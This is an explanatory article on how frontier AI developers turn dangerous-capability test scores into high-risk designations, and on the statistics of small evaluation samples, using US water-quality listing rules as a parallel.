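# Designating AI models as high-risk from threshold exceedances in limited evaluation samples

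## What a high-risk designation is and how it is tied to a test score

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and several sort their models into risk tiers. A model in a high tier gets stricter safeguards: filters that block certain requests, limits on who may use it, and better protection of its weights (its numerical parameters) against theft. A high-risk designation is the formal decision to treat a model as belonging to such a tier. The tiers cover only a few abilities, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

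Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind the policy as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds some level of capability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

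### The terms, in an invented example

Suppose a developer worries about a harm scenario in which criminals use its model to shut down hospitals by breaking into their networks. The developer writes a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would make the scenario realistic: "can break into a typical hospital network without expert help". This threshold can't be measured directly, so an evaluator builds ten mock hospital networks (the tasks) and has the model attack each one five times, for a total of fifty attempts (the runs). The developer sets a cut-off to represent the threshold, say success in 60% of runs. The model succeeds in 33 runs, or 66%. A measured result above the cut-off is called an exceedance, and the developer designates the model as high-risk because of it.

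The designation can still be wrong. If the mock networks lacked the intrusion monitoring that real hospitals use, and the model would fail against a real hospital's network, the developer has put it in a tier whose threshold it does not meet. This is a false designation. Suppose a second model succeeds in 24 runs, or 48%, and stays out of the tier. If the evaluator stopped every run after an hour, and the model would have broken in given a day, the developer has left out a model that meets the threshold. This is a missed designation. The runs were counted correctly in both cases, but the 60% was a poor stand-in for the threshold under those conditions. Chance also adds errors, since ten other networks or another fifty runs would have produced a somewhat different total.

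The two errors harm different people. A false designation harms legitimate users and the developer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model offered with two levels of safeguards), Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. A missed designation leaves a dangerous ability in circulation without the filters, and harms the victims of any resulting attack. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, it seems right to worry more about missed designations. But false designations still do harm, and a developer that designated every model high-risk would learn nothing from its tests.

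### A different "high-risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also uses the term "high-risk", but with a different meaning. It classifies AI systems by the purpose their provider intends, and their capability hardly matters. Software for ranking job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness can be high-risk even if it is crude, and so can the safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that could coach someone through making a pathogen may not be high-risk under the Act, as long as its provider does not intend it for one of the listed uses.

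Another part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", is closer to the companies' tiers. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The presumption therefore depends on the amount of computation used in training, not on a test score. The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the European Commission may classify models on other grounds. Classification under the Act creates a duty to evaluate the model, whereas a company evaluates a model before deciding on its designation.

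The two regimes overlap in the companies' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses systemic risk under the Act's code of practice, and it overlaps with the framework that contains OpenAI's own tiers. Anthropic uses the same definitions of dangerous chemical and biological ability in both its voluntary policy and the compliance framework it wrote for European and Californian law.

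### The current tiers

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and its *Preparedness Framework* sets out what each one triggers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines High in *Strengthening cyber resilience* and Critical in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Both definitions use the term "zero-day exploit", which means attack code for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

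Anthropic's thresholds for weapons are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The policy refers to "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from the company's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to report test results.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) governs Google DeepMind's models. It has an upper tier, the Critical Capability Level, and a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, which Google added in that version. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for version 3.1, says the lower tier is meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. Alert thresholds are separate from these tiers and are set slightly below each Critical Capability Level to give early warning.

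| Tier | What the model can do | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High (cyber) | Build working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI: Critical (cyber) | Find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | The same, plus safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release |
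| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections: real-time filters, access controls, a continuing search for ways around the filters, security against theft of weights |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons of catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong, across a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
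| Google: alert threshold | Come near enough to a Critical level that it may get there before the next full assessment | Closer analysis, with experts as needed, and a response plan |
| Google: Tracked Capability Level | Create a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Proportionate safeguards and a review of the remaining risk |
| Google: Critical Capability Level | Create a heightened risk of severe harm | A similar review with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and a recommended level of security for the weights |

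The triggers are less firm than the table makes them look. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 its policy has had two lists for each threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ widely at CB-2. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already has, while its recommendation to the industry would probably mean security against well-resourced attackers at about the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google also reserves the option to accept a lower level of security where, for example, comparable models from other companies are no better protected.

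### Where judgment enters the chain

Google's method for the first step, from harm scenario to threshold, is the most explicit of the three. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the Critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. Someone has to decide which paths are foreseeable and which capabilities an attacker could do without. The definitions also depend on the size of the harm. Google's Tracked and Critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons both describe help to attackers with low to medium resources, but they differ in whether the resulting harm is "significant" or "severe". A test of the model's skill in biology cannot by itself show which level applies, because the evaluator also has to estimate how many people would die.

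Anthropic uses footnotes to clarify the terms in its CB-2 threshold. A "well-resourced team" is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. The "small number" of specialists whom the model would replace might be hundreds. Catastrophic means comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These notes help, but the definitions are still choices, and the wording of the thresholds changes. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. In July it revised its threshold for automated AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". A change in wording can therefore move a model into a different tier even if all its test scores stay the same.

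The next step is to replace the threshold with a cut-off, which may match it only loosely, as the Mythos 5.1 card shows. Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test that bear on CB-1. The first consisted of two long virology tasks in which the model had to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and the cut-off was a score of 0.80. The second was a multiple-choice virology test with images, and the cut-off was the average score of human experts, 0.221. In the third, the model had to design DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus and also evade DNA suppliers' screening. Its lower cut-off required the model to satisfy all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method.

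Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the multiple-choice test, and met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The 0.58 is more than two and a half times the expert average, but the two earlier Claude models in the comparison scored 0.55 and 0.59. Every recent model clears the cut-off by such a wide margin that it no longer distinguishes between them. Answering multiple-choice questions better than virologists is also far from being able to help a science graduate make and use a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes results above these cut-offs only as "notable".

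Scores also depend partly on choices about how a test is built and graded. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the multiple-choice test to work with newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic treats these shifts as unimportant, and they are, because all four scores are far above the 0.221 cut-off. But a drop of 0.03 or 0.04 would bring the 0.81 on the first long virology task below 0.80. The DNA test has a worse problem. Anthropic says the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would never produce a functioning virus, and the company intends to drop the test.

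The model exceeded the thresholds on two kinds of test and clearly fell short on the other, and Anthropic had no formula for combining the results. The summary at the front of the card states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the section on the tests concludes only that it "may cross" the threshold. The designation was precautionary. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1, as it had treated earlier ones, because it could not confidently say otherwise. Anthropic also notes that it may spend less effort on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is sensible for safety but doesn't help anyone trying to learn what the scores mean.

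Test scores matter even less for CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the decision rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its strategic sense, ideas and technical guidance. In one exercise, experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (equal to a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, nobody gave a 4, and Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the next model also fell short, but asked what kind of higher number would have led to the opposite verdict.

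Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It had already moved away from evaluations specified in advance by October 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or err on the side of caution, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Google writes that its own assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had passed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

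The argument for flexibility has merit. A developer that had committed in 2024 to the virology test with the 0.221 cut-off would now be basing designations on a test that no longer distinguishes between its models. But outsiders cannot check a decision if they cannot tell whether any test result would have changed it. Google's alert thresholds have a similar weakness. When a model passes one, Google's response may include moving the threshold, provided it judges that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable. That may be right in a given case, since early-warning thresholds go out of date quickly, but it means that a model can exceed a threshold and Google can then set a new cut-off without changing the model's tier. A developer could address much of this objection, without binding itself to a formula, by writing down before the test what result would change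 its mind.

Developers also sometimes apply safeguards without a designation. Anthropic put expanded biological safeguards on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 although it judged both models below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites Mythos 5 as evidence that developers already make many real decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes intermediate levels based on which bottlenecks a model removes for an attacker.

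### What a test must settle in OpenAI's "Critical"

Cybersecurity seems like the easiest domain to score, because an attack either works or fails. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. But the flaws in these exercises are planted for players to find, whereas the tiers are about systems whose owners have tried to remove every flaw.

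The Critical threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out for its Astra model in August 2026, asks for functional zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", developed without human intervention. Nearly every word needs a decision before anyone can run a test:

- "Functional" needs a success rate. An exploit that works once in ten attempts may be enough for a patient attacker.
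- "All severity levels" needs a severity scale and at least one task at each level. It also needs a rule for the model that finds a great many serious flaws and no minor ones.
- "Hardened" needs a list of defences that the evaluator switches on, and the evaluator has to say whether anybody is watching the network during the attack.
- "Real-world critical systems" needs a population to sample from. Evaluators can hardly attack a working power station, so they use copies or stand-ins and have to argue that these are as hard to break into as the originals.
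- "Without human intervention" needs a line between setting up the task and helping with it. Telling the model which program contains a flaw is arguably help.

"Many" is the hardest word to interpret, because it can mean a count or a share. Suppose there are 50,000 hardened critical systems in the world and a model can break into 2% of them. That is 1,000 systems, which most people would call many. If the developer reads the word as a share and sets the cut-off at half of the tasks, the model is far below the Critical threshold. If the developer reads it as a count, the model is well over the threshold, but a small test will probably not show it. If an evaluator picks 20 of the 50,000 systems at random, the model will break into none of them with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

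## Choosing the decision rule and the number of tasks

Any rule that designates models as high-risk based on a count of successes will sometimes, by chance, miss a capable model or flag a weak one. How often these errors occur depends on how many successes the rule requires and how many tasks the evaluator sets. American water regulators argued about the equivalent numbers for water samples for well over a decade, and their calculations apply to AI almost unchanged.

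### The 10% rule for polluted water

Section 303(d) of the US Clean Water Act requires every state to list its impaired waters. Inspectors sample a stretch of river a few times a year and compare each sample with a numeric limit, such as a maximum count of faecal bacteria. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to list a stretch when more than 10% of its samples exceeded the limit. The state must then work out how much pollution the water can take and make polluters cut back.

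Smith, Ye and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical Assessment of Violations of Water Quality Standards under Section 303(d)*, objected that this "raw-score" rule doesn't account for chance. The guideline tolerates a river that breaks the limit exactly 10% of the time. But if nine samples are taken from that river, a single bad one makes 11% and puts the river on the list, and the chance of at least one bad sample is $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%$. With ten samples, the rule needs two bad ones, so the chance of a false listing falls to 26%. Sample sizes this small were normal. Virginia, which monitored its waters more than most states, took about eight samples per station in each two-year assessment. More sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a large set of samples from this river still comes out above 10% nearly half the time (42% with 100 samples).

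Smith and colleagues proposed a binomial test instead. The state first decides what rate of false listings it will accept, say 10%. If a river's true rate of bad samples is $p$, the chance of finding $k$ or more bad ones among $n$ independent samples is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The state sets $p$ to 0.10 and looks for the smallest $k$ that keeps this probability at or below the accepted rate. It uses the same data as before and changes only the number of bad samples that triggers a listing.

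With 20 samples, the raw-score rule lists a river as polluted once three samples break the limit, while the binomial test requires five. The binomial test is therefore more likely to miss a river that really is polluted, such as one that breaks the limit 25% of the time.

| Samples | Bad samples that trigger a listing | False listings (true rate 10%) | Missed listings (true rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
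| 20 | 3 or more | 32% | 9% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 23% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 41% |
| 10 | 2 or more | 26% | 24% |
| 34 | 6 or more | 12% | 11% |
| 40 | 7 or more | 10% | 10% |

No trigger makes both errors small at 20 samples. Where the parties can't agree on which error matters more, Smith and colleagues suggest choosing the trigger that makes the two error rates roughly equal, and collecting more samples. They recommend the binomial test only above about 20 samples, because neither rule controls both errors below that. They also tried a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the river. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the river is clean gets error rates close to those of the binomial test, and one who starts out 50% sure gets rates close to those of the raw-score rule. So part of the disagreement over which rule to use is about how many rivers are dirty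 to begin with.

Washington State used a binomial test in its 2002–2004 assessment and then dropped it. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Error Analysis for Water Quality Policy 1-11* (2016) explains that the test gave inconsistent results across pollutants and missed more impaired waters than the raw-score rule when datasets were small, as they often were in Washington. Smith and colleagues found that with nine samples and a true exceedance rate of 25%, the binomial test misses an impaired river 60% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the raw-score rule. For acidity, temperature and dissolved oxygen, Washington went back to a 10% rule, applied it to each of the last ten years separately, and added a minimum of three bad samples over the decade. Where there are fewer than ten samples a year, the minimum strongly reduces false listings but also strongly increases the risk of misses.

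California chose a binomial test despite objections from environmental groups, who argued, with some justification, that it was biased towards leaving waters off the list. In the memo *Evaluation of the Environmental Caucus's Binomial Method Critique*, Saiz (2004), a member of the state water board's staff, worked through the proposed rule for ten samples, which required three bad ones for a listing. The rule would miss a river about 68% of the time if its true rate of bad samples was 20%, about 38% if the rate was 30%, and about 6% if it was 50%. The groups wanted to lower the tolerated rate to 5% and accept a much higher risk of false listings. One bad sample in ten would then have been enough for a listing, and Saiz calculated that false listings would outnumber misses by about four to one, averaged over the possible true rates. He concluded that only a larger sample reduces both errors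 at once.

Florida's standards said that pollutants should never exceed their limits, yet the state listed a water body only when it had 90% confidence that at least 10% of samples exceeded the limit. In 2005 the EPA decided that Florida had in effect changed its standard by allowing water to exceed the limit 10% of the time. According to EPA's *Detailed Review of the IWR Binomial Statistical Test*, the agency later changed its mind and accepted that the 10% was an allowance for bad data, such as contamination during sampling, which makes clean water look polluted. Both interpretations produced the same lists. Florida also required only 80% confidence to put a water body on a preliminary "planning list", did not apply the test to acutely toxic pollutants, and could list a water body on overwhelming evidence regardless of the count.

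### Tasks in place of water samples

The table applies unchanged to an AI evaluation, with tasks in place of water samples, solved tasks in place of bad samples, and a designation in place of a listing. For example, a developer might tolerate a model that solves 10% of some kind of attack task but want to catch one that solves 25%. If the developer runs 20 tasks and designates any model that solves three or more, there is a 32% chance of falsely designating the weaker model and a 9% chance of missing the stronger one.

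The developer has to choose these two rates before using the table, and the question from Florida comes up again. A developer might tolerate a 10% success rate because attackers would need a more reliable tool to do harm, or because the automatic grader passes some attempts it shouldn't. In the second case, the developer can inspect the successes by hand and has no reason to tolerate one that turns out to be real. For abilities where a single success could be catastrophic, the tolerated rate should probably be close to zero, much as Florida allowed acutely toxic pollutants to exceed the limit no more than once in three years.

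A rule can also be so strict that it misses most of the models it is meant to catch. The lower cut-off in Anthropic's DNA-design test required the model to succeed on all ten pathogens. A model that could succeed on 90% of such pathogens would pass all ten with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$, so the test would miss it about two times in three.

### What zero successes rule out

Failing to show that a river is over the limit is different from showing that it is under. The Washington Department of Ecology tabulated the samples needed for each conclusion at 95% confidence, again with a limit of 10%. Two bad samples out of two are enough to conclude that a river is over the limit, and so are five out of 20. To conclude that it is under the limit, the state needs at least 29 samples with no bad ones, or 103 if five are bad. So 20 samples can't show that a river is under the limit at this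 confidence, and any count from zero to four bad samples supports neither conclusion. The same applies to an evaluator with 20 tasks, and when the result supports neither conclusion, the developer has to decide whether to make a precautionary designation.

The bound behind the figure of 29 takes two lines to derive. If a model solves each task with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it solves none of $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who has seen zero successes can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest rate still open is therefore the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

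$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all 20 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 14%, so a model that solves one task in eight could still have produced that result. For large $n$ the bound is roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a success rate of 1% therefore takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Ruling out a model that could break into 2% of hardened systems would take 149 systems. The trials have to be independent and use tasks drawn from the relevant population, so repeated runs at the same task or ten variants of one scenario don't count as separate trials.

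*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this problem. They assume that the capability is present at some threshold rate $p_0$ or above, and ask what data would justify rejecting that assumption. This reverses the burden of proof in the binomial test for rivers, where the state starts by assuming that the water is clean. They derive exact tests for any number of trials and successes, with curves showing how often each test would correctly clear a model. They applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings of "no capability" rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

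The curves matter because a safe model can also fail such a test. If the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%, the model has a 78% chance of solving at least one task in 299 trials, in which case the evaluator can't clear it. Allowing one success raises the required number of trials to 473. To have a good chance of clearing a model that is only somewhat below the threshold, an evaluator needs many more trials than the bound requires.

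Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same bound to eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most of them measure how often a model gives harmful answers rather than what it is able to do, but the same calculation applies. Seven of the eight are large enough for a clean result to rule out a rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. The AdvBench suite, for example, has 520 prompts, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of completing it without a harmful answer. An evaluator comparing two models needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model has half the old one's 1% rate.

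For very rare events, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A clean result on 100,000 prompts shifts the odds between a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a rate of half that by a factor of only 1.6. Kaur's argument seems right for rare harmful answers, but it applies less to capability tests, where developers mostly worry about models that succeed fairly often once set up properly.

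### Intervals for small test sets

When the count isn't zero, evaluators who report any uncertainty usually give the success rate $\hat p$ with error bars from the normal approximation:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, but the average of 20 pass-or-fail results often doesn't. With zero successes out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the success rate were certain to be 0%, while the exact upper bound is 14%. With one success, the formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

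Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly this goes wrong. They simulated test results for models whose true success rates they had set themselves, with between 3 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. An interval that claims 95% confidence should contain it 95% of the time. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation managed only 92.5%. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards the middle and never collapses to zero width:

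$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For one success out of 20 it runs from 0.9% to 24%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also found that the Wilson interval performed best for a single pass-or-fail rate in simulations with 15 to 100 items. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, was overconfident nearly everywhere in the same simulations. Arawjo's software does not print any statistics for fewer than 15 items. This minimum is partly a convention, but it would rule out statistics on Anthropic's ten pathogens and its two long virology tasks.

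For clearing a model, the exact bound still looks safer than Wilson's. The one-sided Wilson bound for zero successes out of 20 is 12%, but a model with a true rate of 12% would produce that result about 8% of the time, more often than the nominal 5%. Bowyer and colleagues regard exact intervals as too wide, which is a fair criticism when the aim is to describe performance, but the extra width guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, which is useful for a safety decision.

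Intervals also matter when a model exceeds the cut-off. In the invented hospital example, the model succeeded in 33 of 50 runs (66%), above the 60% cut-off. Even if all 50 runs were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 52% to 78%. The developer may still be right to designate the model, but its true success rate could be well below the cut-off.

### Several capabilities at once

Developers test a model for many abilities before release, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Washington's rule for rivers has the same flaw, because one bad year in ten is enough to list a river. A river that exceeds the limit 5% of the time, half the rate the rule allows, has a 12% chance of looking bad in any one year if the state samples it monthly. Over ten years, it has a 71%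 chance of being listed.

The simplest way to limit false alarms across several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and an accepted error rate of 5%, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.5% of the time. For 20 tasks and a tolerated solve rate of 10%, this raises the trigger from five solved tasks to seven. A model with a true solve rate of 25% would then be missed 79% of the time instead of 41%. For a dangerous capability, the reduction in false alarms does not justify so many more misses. It seems better to keep the original trigger, accept some false alarms, and follow up each alarm with a fresh set of tasks.

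A developer that declares a model free of ten capabilities only when all ten tests come out clean doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because a model with even one of the capabilities would pass that capability's test at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed if the developer publishes ten separate findings of absence and wants 95% confidence that all ten are right. Ruling out a rate of 1% then takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

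Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out the Bonferroni correction for this setting and a less strict one due to Simes. The Simes correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and holds the strongest to 0.5%, the next to 1%, the next to 1.5% and so on. A pass on the Simes test shows only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, and identifying which one takes a further step. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when the results are closely related. Arawjo warns of this for comparisons between models that share test items, and recommends methods that account for the overlap.

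### Getting by with fewer tasks

Good tasks are expensive, so evaluators have reason to look for rules that need fewer of them. One option is to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator picks two rates to tell apart, $p_0$ and $p_1$, and after $n$ tasks with $S$ successes calculates how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* gives the formula in logarithms:

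$$L_n = S \log \frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n - S)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 10\%$ and $p_1 = 25\%$, each solved task multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.5 and each failed task multiplies it by 0.83. To hold both error rates to roughly 10%, the evaluator designates the model as high-risk when the ratio passes 9 and stops without a designation when it falls below 1/9. The test can therefore end after three tasks if the model solves them all, or after 13 if it fails them all. A test with a fixed number of tasks needs 40 to achieve the same error rates.

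Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a sequential test of this kind needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the water dispute, *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2017) compared such a test with California's binomial test and found that the sequential test reached similar error rates with fewer samples on average.

The savings shrink when the model is near the threshold. One success and five failures leave the ratio almost unchanged, so a model that solves about one task in six can keep the test going past 40 tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation more efficient, similarly reports that comparing closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark. The evaluator also still has to supply the two rates. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), setting such margins often takes statistical expertise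 or domain knowledge.

Early stopping is only safe with a rule designed for it. An evaluator might instead check Washington's table for fixed samples after every task and designate the model the first time the count is high enough. With a true rate of 10% and up to 20 tasks, this gives a false designation 9% of the time, compared with 4% for a single check at the end. The error rate is higher still if the evaluator keeps adding tasks until the result looks right.

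*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes stopping when the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough from stopping when the estimate is precise enough, and prefers precision for most AI evaluations, including safety assessments. For a designation, stopping based on the strength of evidence seems better because the developer has to answer a yes-or-no question and may not need to know whether the rate is 40% or 60%. Precision matters more if the developer also wants to publish the rate. Both approaches can fail if the evaluator chooses later tasks based on earlier results, or if the model's behaviour changes during the test.

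A more discriminating test can reduce the number of trials needed by more than a better stopping rule can. In an invented example, Kaur describes an expert red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts that draw out harm at a rate of 0.1% from a dangerous model and 0.05% from a safe one takes about 4,400 prompts. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure is weak evidence of safety, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt builds on the last.

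The remaining option is to use the measured values instead of only counting how many exceed the limit. A count treats a sample just over the limit the same as one at ten times the limit. Smith, Zahran and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of water quality using acceptance sampling by variables*, used the measured concentrations and found that they needed fewer samples for the same error rates, provided that certain assumptions held. Telling a river that breaks its limit 10% of the time from one that breaks it 25% of the time, with both error rates at 10%, takes 40 samples if the state only counts the bad ones. If the measurements follow a bell curve, it takes about 27, or 18 if the state already knows how widely they spread.

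AI evaluators can do something similar by grading how far a model gets. In the hospital example, a model that reaches the last of eight steps in every run and then trips an alarm scores zero on a pass-or-fail count, the same as a model that can't find the login page. Graded scores distinguish the two after a handful of runs, and from them the developer can see that a slightly better model might succeed. But the statistical gain depends on how the scores are distributed, and scores for staged attacks often bunch at the steps where models get stuck instead of following a bell curve. Partial credit can also mislead evaluators about the threat. If the last step is the hard one, a model that completes seven steps may be no closer to a working attack than one that completes four. Evaluators who use graded scores still have to decide which score corresponds to an attack that would shut the hospital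 down.

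## Repeating runs and deciding which result counts

The calculations so far used one result per task, solved or failed. But a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on another. An evaluator has to decide how many times to run each task and how to combine the results, and either decision can move a model across a cut-off.

### How much one run varies

Language models write in tokens (words or parts of words) and pick each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 every run should in theory be identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study ran three models with two sets of tools at two temperatures, and repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs. For each combination, the best and worst of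 the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the calculation slightly.

Small differences between runs grow as the model works. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, and then one searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length, so Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more.

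Over 500 tasks, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Differences of a few points matter little on a test that size, but tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer tasks. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so the same inconsistency over 20 tasks would give a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. If the evaluator ran each task once, a model with a true average of 55% on those tasks would exceed a 60% cut-off about one time in six.

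Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than overall scores do. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five identical runs of one model had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios were passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the model, instructions, time limit and other settings on four scientific tasks, and found that about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up.

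Even five runs give little information about a single task. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compared five runs per task with a pilot of 30 runs. The two sets ranked the tasks similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but their average scores differed by more than 0.3 on six of the 40 tasks. In the paper's best condition, the model never passed 16 of the 44 tasks, but by the bound for zero successes, five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

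### Average, at least once, or every time

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ in each run. The average success rate over many runs estimates $p$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance of success in all $k$ is $p^k$. An evaluator can also require some number in between, such as three successes out of five.

| Success rate per run | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
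|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

The same set of runs can therefore produce very different headline figures. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one model three times on 107 tasks in operations research (planning and scheduling problems). The model solved 27% of tasks in an average run, 44% at least once and 13% all three times.

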